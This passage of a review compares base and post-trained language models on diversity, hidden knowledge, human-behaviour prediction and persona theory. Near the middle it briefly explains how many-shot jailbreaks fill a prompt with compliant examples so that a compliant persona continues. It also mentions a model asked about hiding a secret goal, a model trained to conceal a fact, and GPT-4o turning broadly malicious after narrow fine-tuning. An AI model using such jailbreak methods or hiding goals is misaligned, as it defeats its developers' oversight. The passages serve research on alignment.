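On the mathematics problems, power sampling's pass@k stayed above GRPO's at every k beyond 1 and matched the base model's at large k. This shows that single answers can improve without a loss of variety across attempts. Some of that variety may remain because ten rewrites aren't enough to reach the much narrower target distribution. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

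### Training a base model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went beyond sampling and trained base models without any outside labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a model a set of claims and looks for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

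where yᵢ is the label for claim xᵢ and α is a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to one sum that both have the label "true". Without this second term, the search can end with the same label on every claim.

The search starts from about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a lower-scoring set of labels to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the resulting labels.

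They compared this with training on correct labels, or on crowdworkers' labels for the helpfulness task:

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim from TruthfulQA true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
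| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

When the researchers asked the base models directly, accuracy on the first three tasks was often no better than guessing. The models therefore had knowledge that direct questions didn't bring out. On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so training on human labels would have taught the model to do worse than it could.

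Post-trained chat models also did worse than the fine-tuned base models, but the researchers only prompted the chat models, whereas they trained the base models for each task. The result therefore doesn't show that post-training removed the knowledge. Running the same search on a chat model would be a fairer test.

The method finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance. This is a serious limit for finding latent knowledge, because a set of labels could be coherent if it tracks the truth, but also if it tracks what most educated people believe. TruthfulQA has an answer key, which shows that the labels mostly tracked the truth, but nobody could check this for questions that no human can answer.

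*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) groups this method with Karan and Du's. Both search for outputs that have high probability as a whole under a pretrained model, so they are better suited to bringing out what a base model makes likely than what it represents but assigns low probability.

### Grammar lost and recovered in 101 languages

The experiments so far test what base models can do. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, followed individual items through post-training, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

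For Gemma 4 31B, the base and post-trained versions were both right on 78.2% of the pairs and both wrong on 4.5%. Only the base version was right on 14.5%, and only the post-trained version was right on 2.9%. In all six model families, post-training lost more correct answers than it gained, by a factor of 1.4 to 5. The base model had only a weak preference on most of the lost pairs, and losses were more common in languages with little text on the web.

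Chen and Jumelet also tried other ways of asking. They put a short cue before each sentence that named its language, written either in English or in the language itself, and they asked the model outright which sentence was correct. The table gives Gemma 4 31B's accuracy with every language weighted equally:

| Method | Base model | Post-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities alone | 85.6% | 76.1% | 9.5 points |
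| With a cue in the same language | 88.4% | 78.1% | 10.3 points |
| With a cue in English | 88.1% | 79.8% | 8.4 points |
| Direct question | 84.4% | 82.3% | 2.1 points |

The cues raised the post-trained model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but they helped the base model about as much, so the gap hardly changed. The direct question almost closed the gap, which suggests that much of the knowledge that seemed lost from the sentence probabilities was still available when the model had to choose. But these results are averages, so they don't show whether the model recovered the same items it had seemed to lose.

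The difference in format may explain part of the loss. Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on plain text and the post-trained models inside a chat template, where a lone sentence in Hebrew or Gothic is unusual. Scoring the post-trained models on plain text too would separate the effect of the template from the effect of post-training.

Direct questions can reveal less than sentence probabilities. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 79% of pairs, but chose it in only 57% when asked. Anyone who relied on its answers alone would have concluded that it knew almost no grammar, since guessing gives 50%.

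### What varied answers can tell an investigator

A sampled answer can prove that a model is able to produce something, and comparing a base model's answers with those of its post-trained version can suggest which hidden abilities to test for. If the base model often gives a kind of answer that the post-trained model never gives, an investigator can try to get it from the post-trained model by asking for it directly, changing the prompt or training the model a little further.

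Missing answers are harder to interpret because a sample doesn't show how rare they are. Yang points out that 256 attempts can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. With 4,096 attempts, the higher rate would almost certainly produce a success, while the lower rate would have about a 4% chance of producing one.

The variety of a model's answers is also little evidence of what it represents as true. A model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time will often be right without representing either answer as true. A model trained to conceal one fact could give very different answers to every prompt and omit that fact from all of them. Another model could always give the same answer because there is no other answer to give.

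Probes test more directly what a model represents. They are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, for example to separate true statements from false ones. CCS, a well-known method that needs no labels, looks for a direction in the activity along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues' tests, it scored 67% on the mathematics task, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on helpfulness, well below their own method. Even these figures are generous to CCS, because it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true" and the researchers counted whichever end scored better.

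They also cite an objection by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features besides truth can satisfy such a consistency test. Labels help a researcher identify the right feature, but even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activity, not that the model uses it when answering or that any prompt would elicit it. Sampling shows what the model can say, but not which of its answers, if any, it represents as true.

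## Base models as objects of study in alignment research

Alignment researchers compare an assistant with its base model to find out whether habits such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests came from post-training or from the pretraining text. They also study base models because a single one can write the words of many different characters, including some that no developer would want in an assistant. A third reason is that a base model may predict human behaviour better than an assistant does, because it was trained to match what people wrote.

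### Simulators and their characters

janus developed the idea of many characters in *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022. Most earlier theory about AI risk concerned agents, systems that act to achieve a goal. janus argued that a base model isn't an agent of this kind, although agents appear in the text it produces. It can write a character with one goal and then a character with the opposite goal, or let a character fail because the story is heading that way. janus compared the model to a law of physics, which applies equally to a person with a plan and to a rock. In this vocabulary the model is a simulator, and the characters are simulacra.

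The essay's main claim about variety, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the model's own. A better predictor need not produce wiser characters, because human writing is full of foolish, inconsistent and random behaviour, and matching that behaviour also lowers the model's training loss.

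If a model trained to predict text learns to simulate the people who wrote it, a base model should produce a wide range of characters when the prompt leaves open who is speaking, and a narrower range when the prompt identifies the speaker. This thesis implies less about post-training because it depends on the prediction objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective but changes the data, so an SFT model should simulate whoever wrote the example answers. Reward training replaces the objective, so the thesis gives no reason to expect the original range to survive.

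### Post-training as evidence about one character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this picture to assistants and credits janus, among others, for the idea. In this account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, or personas, and users then mainly interact with one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on it makes characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less probable.

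Suppose a base model writes as one of three characters, a patient expert 10% of the time, a forum regular 60% of the time and a novelist 30% of the time. These characters would give the kind of answer found in the training data with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Updating their shares by Bayes' rule on five such examples raises the expert's share to about 98% and reduces the effective number of characters (of order 2) from 2.2 to 1.05.

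The account therefore predicts that post-training narrows the range of characters by reweighting them rather than deleting them. *The Persona Selection Model* stresses that the result is still a distribution over characters, which the text of a conversation can shift again. In its explanation of many-shot jailbreaks, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, until a compliant character becomes the most likely one to continue the conversation.

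The idea that post-training selects the Assistant's character explains less about the loss of variety within that character. A patient expert could know fifty metaphors for time, so selecting such a character doesn't explain why the model nearly always compares time to a river. That part of the narrowing needs another explanation, such as example answers with little variety or raters who prefer familiar answers.

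Marks and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful people. Marks and colleagues also began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". This is the stock goal of runaway AIs in discussions of AI risk, and they think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that answer.

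Some studies have found internal features specific to post-trained models. In one study, these made up less than 1% of the features, but they often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. So post-training may add something new in the behaviours that alignment researchers most want to explain.

The account is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to decide whether a behaviour supports it, and they attribute many of assistants' strangest mistakes to a model that simulates the Assistant badly. Because the account can explain both human-like and bizarre behaviour, it needs more precise predictions before a diversity measurement could count against it.

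### A coin flip before and after post-training

Marks and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant released in 2025, with its base model. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and cut it off just before the result. Each model had to continue the message rather than answer it. In one version, heads meant answering a question about dice and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply.

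Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers made 50 versions from five tasks the model tends to prefer and five it tends to avoid, switching which side of the coin went with which task. The post-trained model gave the preferred outcome a substantially higher probability, while the base model typically gave both outcomes about 50%.

If we count only heads and tails, the expected heterozygosity in the first example is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. Removing errors can't explain this loss, since the base model's even split is the right prediction. The result also suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues propose that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, that the model may have learned to predict events that suit the Assistant, or that the model itself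 may have acquired preferences.

A simpler possibility is that training made harmful text improbable everywhere, so the model avoids any word that leads towards it. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, without a chat format, it also changed the subject every time. They don't report what the base model did with that list. Testing the model on pairs of harmless tasks, where it prefers one of the two, would help to distinguish a preference from an avoidance of harmful text.

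Post-training has a weaker effect on how models respond to some text outside the chat format. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued it, much as a base model might.

### Predicting what people do

The third use of base models is as models of people, and researchers can check their predictions against real human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's session from the instructions to the last response.

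The researchers ran the transcripts through Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models and recorded the probability p that each model gave to what the person did. The score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 1.557, equivalent to a typical probability of about 21% for each human response.

Base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these differences are slight. The gap was largest on tasks about language and reasoning.

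The gap grew over four generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

Post-training need not have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than it did before fine-tuning, with a d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This fits the mathematics of SFT, which moves a model towards whatever its examples contain.

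### Whether greater determinism explains the gap

Narrowing alone could produce a worse score. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61, and one that gives A 0.95 scores 0.93, which is worse, although A is the most likely choice under both. If post-training only sharpened the base model's predictions, the model's most likely choice would stay the same and would match the person's actual choice just as often.

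Binz and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base models on experiments where people chose from a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were less accurate at predicting the person's choice. Sharpening alone can't explain this, because it makes the most probable option more probable without changing which option that is. Post-training must also have changed which option was most probable in some cases.

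The test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sharpening. The researchers could estimate this by fitting a single temperature to each post-trained model's probabilities and measuring the gap that remains. The temperature would undo uniform sharpening without changing which outputs are most likely.

### Games with and without a history

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much more lopsided result in some settings and the opposite result in others. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The people played against language models, mostly without being told so. The researchers correlated the probability that each model gave to a choice such as "accept" with what people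 did, and the model in each pair with the higher correlation won.

| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. This helps models predict simple one-off decisions, where people stay fairly close to the textbook answer, but not games where players bluff or retaliate. In the matrix games played once, human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' predictions did (0.41 against 0.28).

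Their results for lotteries and single games seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found a gap in every type of experiment, including risky choices and economic games. This may be because Psych-201 transcripts contain all of a person's earlier responses. Base models may be better at continuing one person's pattern, and they lose that advantage when there is no pattern to continue. Scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session would test this.

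Neither study measures diversity directly. A model's predictions could correlate well with human choices and still be far too confident about each one, so these results show that post-training changes which behaviour a model predicts, as well as how much behaviour varies.

### Differences between simulated people

A researcher who wants to replace survey participants with a model needs simulated people who differ from one another as real people do. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* that none of the models they tested matched human diversity, and that preference-trained models were generally less diverse than instruction-tuned ones.

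In the researchers' first task, people chose the colour that goes best with a word, such as "chalk". Each person answered twice for each word, so that variation within a person could be compared with variation between people. Geneticists similarly compare within-group diversity with pooled diversity. If everyone is equally unsure about the colour of "obligation", one person's two answers will differ as much as two people's answers do. If each person has a firm but different view, most of the variation will be between people.

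Murthy and colleagues tested models on 199 words, simulating 150 people per model either by raising the temperature or by putting a different text before each question. Their score measures how much variation between people differs from variation within a person. Humans scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference training reduced the score by about 0.5 on average. If that figure is in the score's own units, it is small compared with the human value.

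In the second task, humans and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was far lower for most models, and models generally did not show more diversity for politicians than for animals.

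Pairs of simulated people agreed no more often than pairs of real people, and sometimes less often. So the variation in the models' answers was mostly noise rather than consistent differences of view. A measure that only counted disagreements would have made these simulated populations look realistic.

Describing a simulated person's age, job and home town didn't increase diversity much, and it helped less than putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. Binz and colleagues similarly found that adding a participant's details changed predictions of that person's responses by a d of at most 0.02 in either direction. They tested this on base models too, so a base model that can write many characters won't necessarily produce the right one from a few demographic facts.

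The study is weak evidence about base models. The only base model it included was Llama 2, which the researchers dropped because it gave too many invalid answers. The other comparisons are between instruction-tuned and preference-trained models, so they do not measure any diversity lost earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each: Meta's Llama-Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after the full procedure.

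When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every version gave 7 most often. The base models' answers were fairly close to an even spread, while the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from it. Here post-training strengthened a favourite that the base model already had, whereas in the study of 15 model pairs, the new favourites were not predictable from the base versions.

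When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, some of the 70-billion-parameter post-trained models used the 11 possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats, as people do. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained model most often produced none.

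West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, against a program that could see their probabilities. The program always chose the best reply to the model's most likely move. The model therefore loses exactly when it makes that move, so its loss rate estimates the average of max p, the reciprocal of the Hill number of order infinity. The table gives the loss rates of the 70-billion-parameter models:

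| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 33% | 14% |
| Base | 49% | 25% |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 48% | 47% |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | 55% | 65% |
| Tülu 3, full procedure | 56% | 67% |
| Llama-Instruct | 67% | 69% |

In hide and seek, the base model used about four effective hiding places and Llama-Instruct about 1.4. SFT accounts for roughly half of the increase in Tülu 3's loss rate in hide and seek, and DPO for most of the rest. In rock paper scissors, SFT didn't raise the loss rate, although the SFT model won less often than the base model and tied more.

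Crowdworkers compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3 model. Across four contests, a base-model poem was always judged the most original and never the most pleasant. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore reward pleasant poems, which may explain part of the loss of diversity. The test was small, with only four topics and five poems per model in each contest.

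### Objections about prompts

A base model's behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. The experiments with an assistant's opening words showed that different prompts can make the same model look varied or repetitive. A prompt can also make a model look incompetent. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with the start of a structured record, which the model completed with its decision. When they used an ordinary ending instead, the total probability that base models gave to the allowed decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

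When they kept the structure fixed, however, the wording mattered little. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation tasks, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They also won about five times as often as the post-trained models, whether both received plain text or both received the chat template. Binz and colleagues tested post-trained models without a template because those models scored best that way, so an unfavourable format doesn't explain the gap there either.

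This reply works for predictions of specific human choices, where the transcript supplies most of the context, but less well for questions about what a base model values. An assistant's answers matter most in its standard setting, the chat format, but a base model has no such setting, and the prompt helps determine which character is speaking. A researcher who reports a base model's "values" from one prompt may therefore be reporting those of one character.

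### Assistant text in pretraining data

The training data of recent base models also includes a great deal of text about assistants and text written by them. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots already influences the characters that current assistants adopt. They also describe deliberately adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data before post-training, and cite Tice and colleagues, who found that extra descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in pretraining made the later assistant behave better or worse. A base model may therefore already reflect some of its developer's intentions.

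Even so, comparing a base model with its own post-trained version shows what the later training changed. Assistant text in pretraining should make the two versions more alike, but the gap between them in predicting people widened over the Qwen generations. The objection does more to weaken claims about where a shared habit came from, such as the metaphors that base models gave after an assistant's greeting.

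### Missing base models

Developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. All 120 pairs in Shapira and colleagues' study have public weights. Marks and colleagues could run the coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model because they work at Anthropic, but outsiders can't repeat it.

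In tests of available models, Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage in correlation grew with size. In bargaining, it rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. In matrix games, it rose from 0.04 to 0.11 across the same size range. Extending this trend to the largest assistants is a guess, since their developers use far more post-training and may use different methods. A developer could settle the question without releasing any weights by running published tests on its own base models and reporting the scores.

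### Outputs that developers remove on purpose

A wide distribution of outputs includes lies, abuse and dangerous instructions, and developers use post-training partly to remove them. West and Potts accept this and don't recommend giving the public untested base models. They also suggest that a loss of skill at unpredictable play could be good for safety, because such play is most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations.

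Whether reduced diversity counts as a loss depends on what the model is for. A simulation of people is less accurate if it leaves out their mistakes and dishonesty, but an assistant should not reproduce these by default. This justifies only some of the reductions described above, because a preference for the number 7 or for one hiding place doesn't protect anyone.

A base model's harmful outputs can also be useful to alignment researchers, because they show which characters post-training has to suppress. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who examined GPT-4o models that became broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples. An internal feature that strongly controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The fine-tuning seems to have brought back a type of character the model had learned in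 pretraining.

Ordinary diversity scores are a poor guide to whether such a character has disappeared. An assistant that adopts a harmful character in one conversation out of 10,000 has an effective number of characters of 1.0002 at order 2, almost the same as the score of 1 for a perfectly consistent assistant. In a million conversations, the harmful character would appear about 100 times. Safety researchers therefore have to search for rare characters directly, with prompts designed to bring them out.
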